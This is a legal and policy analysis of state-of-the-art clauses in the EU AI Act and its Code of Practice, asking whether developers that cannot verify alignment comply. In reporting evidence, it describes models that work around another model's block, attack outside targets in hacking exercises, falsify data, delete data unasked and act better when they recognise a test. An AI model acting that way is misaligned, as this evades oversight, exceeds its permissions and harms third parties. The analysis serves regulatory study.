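# State-of-the-art clauses that tie AI safety duties to current developer practice

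## What a state-of-the-art clause is, and why unverifiable alignment tests it

A state-of-the-art clause is a legal provision that sets a duty by reference to the most advanced technique or knowledge of the day, instead of a fixed rule or number. European data protection law, for example, requires firms that hold personal data to protect it with measures that take account of "the state of the art", but does not specify a cipher or key length. Laws on machinery, factory emissions and nuclear power have similar clauses. So does the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025 for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Code places the state of the art at the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice.

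The Code deals with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. One such risk is loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model. Its likelihood depends a good deal on the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. As of late 2026, no developer can verify that its own models are aligned. A clause that requires the best available methods therefore applies to a problem those methods do not solve, and it is not obvious what the clause requires in that case.

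### Why legislators write such clauses

One reason for these clauses is that AI changes faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the legislature adopted it in 2024, and ChatGPT appeared in between. If the drafters had written the best safety test of 2021 into the text, developers would now be running a test designed for obsolete models. A reference to the state of the art allows the required practice to change, at least in principle, without a new vote.

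The other reason is that regulators know less than firms. A regulator setting a numerical standard has to guess what is achievable. If it guesses too low, firms that could do much better have no reason to, and if it guesses too high, nobody can comply and the rule becomes an unintended ban. A state-of-the-art clause instead requires the firm to find and use the best methods, and a regulator or court checks the result, usually with expert help.

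The drawback of a state-of-the-art clause is that its content comes from the industry it regulates. This matters more for AI than for most products because a handful of developers invent many of the tests for alignment, run them on their own models, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Their current practice therefore largely determines what the clause currently requires of them.

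### Best-effort duties and risk limits

Suppose someone owns an old car with bad brakes. One possible rule requires the owner to get the brakes into the best condition any garage can manage. The best garage in the region fits the best parts that still exist for that model, and the car then needs 30 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. That is a poor result, but nobody could have done better with this car, so the owner has complied and may drive it home.

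Another possible rule forbids driving any car that needs more than 20 metres to stop. Under that rule, the car stays at the garage however good the mechanic was.

The repair rule is a best-effort duty, which requires reducing risk as far as available or reasonable means allow, whatever risk remains. The stopping-distance rule is a risk limit, a level of risk above which the law forbids the activity even if nothing more can be done to reduce it. Strictly, stopping distance is a proxy for risk, as most workable limits are. Residual risk is the danger that remains after the repair, to the driver and to everyone in front of the car. A risk limit caps the residual risk, whereas under a best-effort duty on its own it depends on how far current technology can reduce it.

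A state-of-the-art clause fits most easily with a best-effort duty, since "the best that anyone can do" describes effort. But a legislator can combine it with another duty, for example by putting the repair rule and the stopping-distance rule in one statute, or in two that apply to the same car.

Anyone can find out how bad the car's brakes are by measuring its stopping distance on an empty road. But with an AI model, the best available methods may leave a risk in place and also fail to show how large it is.

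### What current methods can show about a model's alignment

Verifying alignment means having evidence strong enough to establish it, not just tests that have found no problem so far. This high standard requires evidence that good behaviour in tests carries over to use, but not proof that nothing will ever go wrong, which doesn't exist for car brakes either. Good behaviour may not carry over, either because tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet or because the model works out that it is being tested and behaves differently.

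Ability is easier to test than alignment. A model that finds a hidden flaw in a piece of software has usually shown that it can find such flaws, though it may only have exploited the test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. But when models can do dangerous things, whether they would do them matters as much as whether they can, as *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, points out. Good behaviour in a test shows only that the model behaved well in that test.

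OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows how much developers can now measure. One set of trials in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examined what a model did after a second model blocked one of its actions. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. In a similar test with access errors and policy warnings, Sol kept looking for another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so they could not have been part of that training. The company also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and Sol drew 73.

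That is decent evidence that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but it does not show how Astra will behave in settings that OpenAI did not test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Another result in the same card supports this warning. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in very hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), including attacks on simulated outside software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. A developer that had run only the kind of test in which Astra made no attempt to break the rules would have missed this behavior.

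More tests, in more varied situations, would help with this. They help less with the other problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists evaluation awareness among the reasons risk management remains fallible. According to AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit.

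Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Astra rarely misbehaved; in one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo nonetheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the model's awareness of testing and the short time available.

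Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar problem but measures it somewhat differently. Its investigators look at signals inside the model, and a judge model then scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of the transcripts in its automated audit scored at or above the level where awareness connects to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, reports these figures. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

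One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports giving a task with a planted shortcut to Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line telling it that the environment measured its behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, tests that a model recognises will make it look better than it is.

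Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered during the institute's hacking exercises that the environment might be a simulation. Those 60 runs would be misleading in this way if it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were not real. The institute had not settled this question when OpenAI published the card.

Developers can try to exclude the runs in which the model notices the test. OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, and among the cases where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method depends on the model writing down what it has noticed. Anthropic found in June that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Its researchers wrote on Anthropic's alignment blog in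 July that choosing transcripts without any spoken awareness is far from enough to rule out subtler kinds, and that simulated deployments are never perfect copies of real ones. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misalignment.

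Developers still have to reach an overall judgement, and they express it in degrees of likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed in a model is "very unlikely". It bases this conclusion on several supporting claims, some rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such an argument can be careful and may well be right, but it relies on weighing indirect evidence, and its conclusion can change quickly when something unexpected happens.

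In 2026, the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the model's June system card, Anthropic (2026) had described its alignment risk as "very low". By September, in the card for the next version, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not quantify the change. In November, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that "low" was still right, but described Anthropic's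 risk assessments in general as "a function of vibes".

Outside review does not yet solve this problem. When the evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, it used only Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the exercise relatively lightweight and note that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing. They expect later reviews to have different terms. Better access would make the evidence more trustworthy, but reviewers would still rely on tests that a model can recognise as tests.

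### The sufficiency argument

Put a state-of-the-art clause next to this evidence and an argument more or less writes itself. It is called the sufficiency argument in what follows, because its conclusion is that unverified alignment is legally enough:

1. The law requires a developer to apply the state of the art.
2. No existing method verifies that a model is aligned.
3. So the law cannot require the developer to verify that its model is aligned.
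4. So a developer that uses the best existing methods complies with the law, even though nobody knows whether its model is aligned.

Step 1 is a reading of the statute, and it can depend heavily on how the statute defines the state of the art. Step 2 is a claim about the world in late 2026, and the findings above support it. It could become false if someone invents a better method, and under most state-of-the-art clauses the duty would then become more demanding. Step 3 reflects an old legal intuition, expressed in the Roman maxim that there is no obligation to do the impossible. A duty to do what the best methods can do cannot include a result that no method can deliver. Step 4 draws a conclusion about compliance from step 3.

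A developer that skipped the tests for evaluation awareness, or ran last year's tests because they were cheaper, would fail at step 4, so the argument does not excuse doing little. Those who might rely on it are conscientious companies that have run every good test available, have published the unfavourable results along with the favourable ones, and want to release the model.

Step 4 also assumes that no other duty applies, which the list does not state. The owner of the old car complied with the repair rule by going to the best garage, but whether the owner could lawfully drive home depended on whether there was also a stopping-distance rule. For a developer, the other duty might be a limit on risk, though it is unclear how anyone would show that a very rare failure is rare enough. It might instead be a duty to keep a product off the market until someone can show that it is safe, or to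 compensate the people it harms, however careful the developer was. Each of these duties is consistent with steps 1 to 3 but bears on step 4.

Whether the hidden premise holds depends on the rest of the law, not on the words "state of the art" alone. Legislators had to decide what the rest of the law should say long before anyone worried about AI, because the best engineering of the time could not make presses, power stations and chemical plants entirely safe. The question for the Code, and for each of those older laws, is what a firm must do when the best available technique is not good enough.

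## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice mean by state of the art

The AI Act does not define "state of the art", but its rules for general-purpose models use the phrase in three contexts. The first is the amount of computing power above which the law presumes a model to be among the most capable. The second is the technology developers use to detect that a copyright holder has opted out of AI training. The third, and the one relevant to this report, is Article 55(1), which lists the extra duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk.

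Point (a) of that article requires them to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into behaving badly. Point (b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not mention the state of the art. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated text, shows that both points kept their 2024 wording when the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

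A developer that runs the best available tests but ignores the results could therefore still break the law under point (b). That point requires developers to mitigate risks, which means reducing them, but it doesn't say by how much. The legislators may have left "state of the art" out of point (b) on purpose, since they included it in the neighbouring duty. On that reading, a developer that fails to reduce a risk cannot defend itself by pointing to the limits of current techniques. However, EU law generally expects duties to be proportionate, and a regulator judging what is proportionate will soon have to consider what is possible. The stricter reading fits the wording better, but somebody still has to decide how much mitigation is enough, because point (b) sets no risk limit.

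The sufficiency argument starts from the claim that the law requires the state of the art. For Article 55, that claim is accurate about testing but doesn't fully cover what has to happen after the tests.

Point (a) also requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, which are hard to meet together. A protocol becomes standardised once enough people have agreed on it, often after years of committee work, and by then it is rarely the most advanced. Two of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were newer than the model, so a standards body would have had hardly any time to examine them. The Code avoids the problem by dropping the word "standardised" and keeping "state of the art".

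### The Code's definition

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by expert groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept among themselves as the best at assessing and mitigating systemic risk at a given time. A developer that does what all its competitors do has therefore reached best practice but not the state of the art. This partly answers the worry that the industry writes its own duty, because a weak test does not become the state of the art when every developer uses it.

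The word "appropriate" matters at least as much as "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines a measure as appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative approach that goes beyond the state of the art. Under this definition, what a measure achieves matters more than how advanced it is.

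According to Recital (a), one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, appropriate measures will often require developers to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The words "at least" make the state of the art a minimum. The exception is useful mainly for models that lack a dangerous ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, typically rely on what the model is unable to do. For example, an old, simple test may be enough to show that a model fails even easy hacking exercises. But once a model is capable enough for misalignment to be dangerous, the exception does not apply, because no method conclusively rules misalignment out.

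Two other recitals address scientific uncertainty. Recital (f) acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and encourages developers to advance the state of the art. One recognised way to do so is to reach the same level of safety more efficiently, so the state of the art can advance without any model becoming safer. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, the idea in EU law that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious risk. It specifically mentions systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with existing data, and misalignment is a clear example. However, the only specific consequence in recital (g) is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. It does not apply the principle to the decision to release a model.

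### From the drafts to the final text

The placement of "state of the art" in the Code changed considerably over several drafts. The table compares the final text with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

| Task | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (the developer's overall risk policy) | Follows the state of the art | State-of-the-art |
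| Model evaluations | State-of-the-art | At least state-of-the-art |
| Modelling how harm could come about | State-of-the-art | At least state-of-the-art |
| Estimating how likely and how severe it is | Rigorous | At least state-of-the-art |
| Safety mitigations | State-of-the-art | Appropriate |
| Security mitigations | In line with a named outside benchmark | Appropriate |

The final Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to find out about risks and to test whether their mitigations work. The mitigations themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs, need only be appropriate.

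This split came late in the drafting. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, still required state-of-the-art security and safety mitigations that were "proportionate and state-of-the-art". Both requirements were gone by July, and the final text does not explain why. A note in the second draft may explain the change. The drafters wrote that the field of technical mitigation "has few established solutions that are known to work", and that they preferred an approach based on outcomes to a fixed list of measures.

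Whether the change made the Code weaker depends on the risk. Where a modest mitigation is enough to make a risk acceptable, the final Code requires less than the drafts did, because the developer doesn't have to use the best one. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations in the final Code, also omits the third draft's duty to reduce risk further "as appropriate" once it was acceptable.

But the final Code requires more when even the best mitigation leaves a risk too high. Commitment 5 requires appropriate mitigations "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". A developer does not meet that requirement by showing that nobody has better mitigations, though this might have satisfied a duty only to use state-of-the-art mitigations.

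A developer's lawyer could reply that partial mitigations may be "suitable", because the usual EU test of proportionality counts a measure as suitable if it helps towards its aim, even if it doesn't fully achieve it. But the word "ensure" suggests a stricter standard, as does Measure 5.1, which requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to defeat them. It is unclear how robust is sufficient, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lost in Vagueness* that both the Act and the Code underspecify robustness and how to assess it.

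The second draft dealt more openly with cases where no method exists. Developers had to sort each risk into tiers and, for every tier, either describe the mitigations or state that they did not yet exist. They also had to specify when they would not proceed because their mitigations were insufficient. The final Code requires developers to describe the mitigations they "would need to implement" at each tier and no longer lets them state that none exist. It keeps a rule on stopping in Measure 4.2, which allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable under criteria it sets itself.

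### Who decides where the forefront is

The second draft of the Code defined state-of-the-art model evaluations fairly concretely, as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or brings about. Both published methods and companies' unpublished internal methods counted. Benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum did not count, nor did methods that the AI Office had listed as lacking rigour. The draft also proposed that 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state-of-the-art.

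The final Code refers to the forefront, but it does not call for consulting a majority of researchers, list rejected methods, or mention what companies keep private.

Suppose a developer builds a probe that can tell, from signals inside a model, whether the model has recognised a test, and keeps the probe secret. Its competitors can hardly be in breach for failing to use a method they have never heard of. The developer itself might be, because the final definition covers "research, governance, and technology" and does not require publication. The Code also calls for a purposive interpretation, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A developer that reported the results of a worse test while holding a better one would struggle to explain how it was at the forefront. Inventing the probe has therefore raised the standard the developer must meet, which gives it some reason not to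 invent another.

Even when methods are widely known, developers may disagree about which to use. To detect evaluation awareness, Anthropic looks partly at signals inside the model, whereas OpenAI, in its replayed coding tasks, relied on what the model wrote. If only one of these methods is at the forefront, a company that relies on the other is behind. If both are, "state of the art" sets a lower bar than it seems to. It isn't obvious which interpretation is right, and the definition doesn't help much.

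Comparing companies can narrow the question down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that when the same gap appears across developers, the technical methods may be underdeveloped, or they may exist in the research literature but no company has wanted to pay for them. Under the Code's definition, a method must exist to be part of the state of the art, but it can qualify even if every company neglects it, and then every company falls short.

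In practice, the developer first decides what counts as state of the art. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and the AI Office can ask for those reasons. The AI Office can also issue guidance. In a statement found in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the drafting groups urged it to do so continually as new developments arise. They also wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. With so few companies, many of the people best able to judge what is state of the art probably work for one of them.

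The forefront can also move after a model's release. Developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also update their report to the AI Office on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods, so a better alignment test, whoever invents it, could require a developer to revisit its safety case for a model it has already released.

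### What the Code requires of an alignment test

An appendix to the Code requires developers to test models using at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming after detecting an evaluation. This is a best-effort duty, so a developer can meet it even if some deception still occurs.

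The same appendix also requires developers to ensure that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. It does not limit this duty to what the state of the art allows. Read literally, developers must achieve external validity, not just try to. It is doubtful that anyone can currently do so for alignment, because models often recognise tests. On this literal reading, step 3 of the sufficiency argument misreads the Code, which does require something that probably no current method delivers.

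The glossary allows a milder reading, under which a developer may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. A company that honestly reports how often its model recognises tests has documented such a difference, although its results are no better a proxy for real-world behaviour than before. The AI Office will probably prefer this reading, since the literal one would put the developer of any strongly test-aware model in breach. But the milder reading comes close to letting developers disclose that their tests are invalid instead of requiring valid ones. The decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable would then rest on uncertain results.

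### Whether the best available can still be unacceptable

The AI Act has no general rule on how the state of the art relates to acceptable risk. It comes closest in its provisions on high-risk systems, which cover uses of AI in areas such as medical devices, hiring and policing. These provisions do not govern general-purpose models as such, but they address the state of the art and acceptable risk together.

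Article 8 of the 2024 text requires high-risk systems to meet a list of requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This standard is lower than the Code's, because a technique published last month may be at the forefront but is not yet generally acknowledged. One of the listed requirements, Article 9 on risk management, requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable.

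An AI system that sets doses of a drug might, very rarely, get one badly wrong, even though its developer has applied every known safeguard and nobody in the field knows how to prevent the remaining errors. Is the developer allowed to sell the system?

On one reading of Article 9, a system whose risk remains unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures has to stay off the market. The article mentions feasibility and acceptability separately. If doing everything feasible were always enough, the words about acceptable residual risk would add nothing, and courts try not to read legislation in a way that makes words redundant.

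The developer could argue instead that the risk is acceptable until someone finds a fix, because nobody can currently reduce it further. Article 8 supports this argument by making the state of the art relevant to every requirement on the list, including the one about acceptable risk. Article 9(3) also supports it, because it limits the article to risks that developers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing information. A risk that nobody can mitigate might therefore fall outside Article 9. The argument resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but without the upper limit on risk that British regulators also impose.

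Both readings are possible because the legislators did not define "acceptable". They could have set a number, or added a sentence on what follows when every feasible measure falls short. Article 15 of the Act has a similar gap. As Tamponi and colleagues note, it requires an appropriate level of robustness but contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and developers have to wait for technical standards to supply the detail.

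The developer's reading is at least arguable for the drug-dosing system, because doctors can count its errors and weigh them against the patients it helps. The reading is much weaker when nobody knows how large the risk is, because a misalignment risk that is "as low as anyone can get it" could be tiny or enormous.

The Code supports this reading less than Articles 8 and 9 do. Its commitment on acceptable risk does not mention the state of the art, and Measure 4.1 requires the developer to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. But the developer writes those criteria, and no definition in the Code prevents it from treating the limits of current technique as a reason to accept a risk.

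## What signing the Code of Practice does in law

The Code's legal weight determines whether the AI Office must accept a signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk. That weight is limited because the Code is voluntary. The duties come from Article 55(1) of the AI Act and apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code.

### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers three ways to show that they meet those duties. They can follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, they can rely on a code of practice. Or they can show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

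Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities treat a firm that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, until someone proves otherwise. If a standard prescribed alignment tests and a pass mark, and a model passed, the AI Office would have to prove that the developer had nonetheless broken the law. Signing the Code does not shift the burden of proof in this way, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

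No harmonised standard covers Article 55 yet. The standards that the European Commission requested in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are for high-risk systems, and even those are late, according to a general Commission FAQ. The lack of an Article 55 standard may be better for alignment, because a presumption of conformity based on tests that models can recognise would make the sufficiency argument much stronger than it is under the Code.

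### What a signatory gains

Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 set out the main benefits of signing. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office can then check a developer against a list of measures without working out from scratch what Article 55 requires. Signatories also benefit from "increased trust". If the Commission fines a signatory, it may count commitments that the developer has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor, but signing alone would not qualify.

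A non-signatory has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with the Code's. A non-signatory may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how the company works. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that decline to sign it. A non-signatory whose alignment tests fell short of the Code's standard would have to argue that they were adequate anyway.

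These benefits have limits. The European Commission acknowledges in an FAQ that its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU courts protect firms that rely on clear official assurances, but the Commission has not assured anyone that following the Code is always enough. It calls adherence only a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance", so a firm could follow the Code and still fail to show that it complies with the Act.

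The European Commission also states, in its questions and answers on the Code, that the Code imposes no obligations of its own. So a developer that skips a measure may still have met the underlying legal duty by other means, and following every measure does not guarantee that it has met the duty.

The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That promise expired on 2 August 2026.

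### The adequacy assessment and the lost power to extend the Code

A code of practice helps a developer in this way only if the EU has assessed it as adequate. The Commission found the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately assessed the code and agreed.

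Adequacy under Article 56(6) means that a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A finding of adequacy does not certify any model or any developer's acceptance criteria. The Commission also noted that it would keep monitoring the Code and might need to adapt it.

Under the 2024 text of Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" (European Union, 2024). The Act did not explain what this would mean for a company that had refused to sign, though it would presumably have made the Code harder to ignore. The Commission did not use the power, and it still described the Code as voluntary when it last updated its questions and answers on 20 July 2026. A week later, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, removed the power by replacing Article 56(6) with a version that omits it.

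The Commission can still write binding detail without a new law. According to its guidelines, it may adopt "common specifications" if the harmonised standards it requests are late or unsatisfactory.

### Who has signed

The European Commission maintains the official list of signatories on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026, the list included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these smaller companies probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the Safety and Security chapter does not affect them for now.

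xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The Article 55 duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers, which it exercises through the AI Office, took effect. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

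The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes two triggers for an evaluation: the developer has supplied insufficient information, or the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, has issued an alert about a systemic risk.

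Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), and anything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps alignment because a developer that never sees the tests cannot train its next model on them, even by accident.

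Finding independent evaluators may be harder, because few organisations can test for deception and the Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, might have trouble qualifying as independent.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures, up to the withdrawal or recall of a model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

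The AI Office may not have the staff to use all this. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

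The Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to a number of developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

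In July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about hacking incidents involving their models, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October, the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

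That investigation has raised the question of whether the Act even covers a model that escapes from a test. According to the Commission's general FAQ, the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. But its FAQ on the guidelines treats a model as on the market once the developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or that affects people's rights in the EU. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that helps run a commercial service, but not one that has only been used in tests. If the research exclusion applies, the Article 55 duties would not apply to some of the accidents that reveal most about a model's alignment.

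As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of general-purpose models or opened formal proceedings to do so.

### When a developer follows the Code and the risk still looks too high

Suppose a signatory releases a model after following every measure in the Code. Its alignment tests are at the forefront of research, and its reports are complete and on time. The company concluded that the risk of loss of control is acceptable under criteria it wrote and justified. The AI Office reads the reports and thinks the risk is too high.

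The Office would probably first dispute that the company followed the Code at all. It could do so by finding the company's justification of its criteria insufficient under Measure 4.1. If the Office accepts the justification as a fair attempt but still disagrees with the conclusion, the table shows what the Commission can do.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 91 | No breach |
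| Evaluate the model | Article 92 | No breach; insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request mitigation | Article 93(1)(b) | No breach; an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | No breach; the step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Order urgent interim measures | Implementing Regulation, Article 5(3) | Apparent breach and a risk of serious damage |
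| Fine the developer | Article 101 | A breach, or failure to comply with a request |

The two entries under Article 93 are the important ones. Point (a) of the first paragraph of the European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55. For a systemic risk, the Commission therefore has to use point (b) or (c), and neither requires it to show that the developer did anything wrong. The developer cannot defend against such a request by showing that it adhered to the Code or that nobody else could have made the model safer.

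If a mitigation is available, such as cutting the model off from the internet or monitoring it more closely, point (b) is the natural legal basis for requiring it. The developer may well offer the mitigation itself. Article 93 provides for a structured dialogue in which a developer can propose commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the settlements that companies reach in EU competition cases. This seems the most likely outcome, because both sides avoid arguing about how dangerous the model is.

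If no known mitigation would reduce the risk enough, the Commission's only remaining option is point (c), which takes the model off the market. Read literally, point (c) does not require an evaluation. A court would probably still want one, because it would be odd to require less evidence for withdrawing a model than for adding a safeguard to it.

The harder problem is what evidence the evaluation has to find. A "substantiated" concern suggests positive evidence of danger, and some models have behaved in ways that provide it, as Astra did in the simulated hacking exercises. But if a model behaves well in every test and often recognises that it is being tested, the Office's evaluators will have results about as uninformative as the developer's. They can say that nobody has verified the model's alignment, but that is true of every model on the market.

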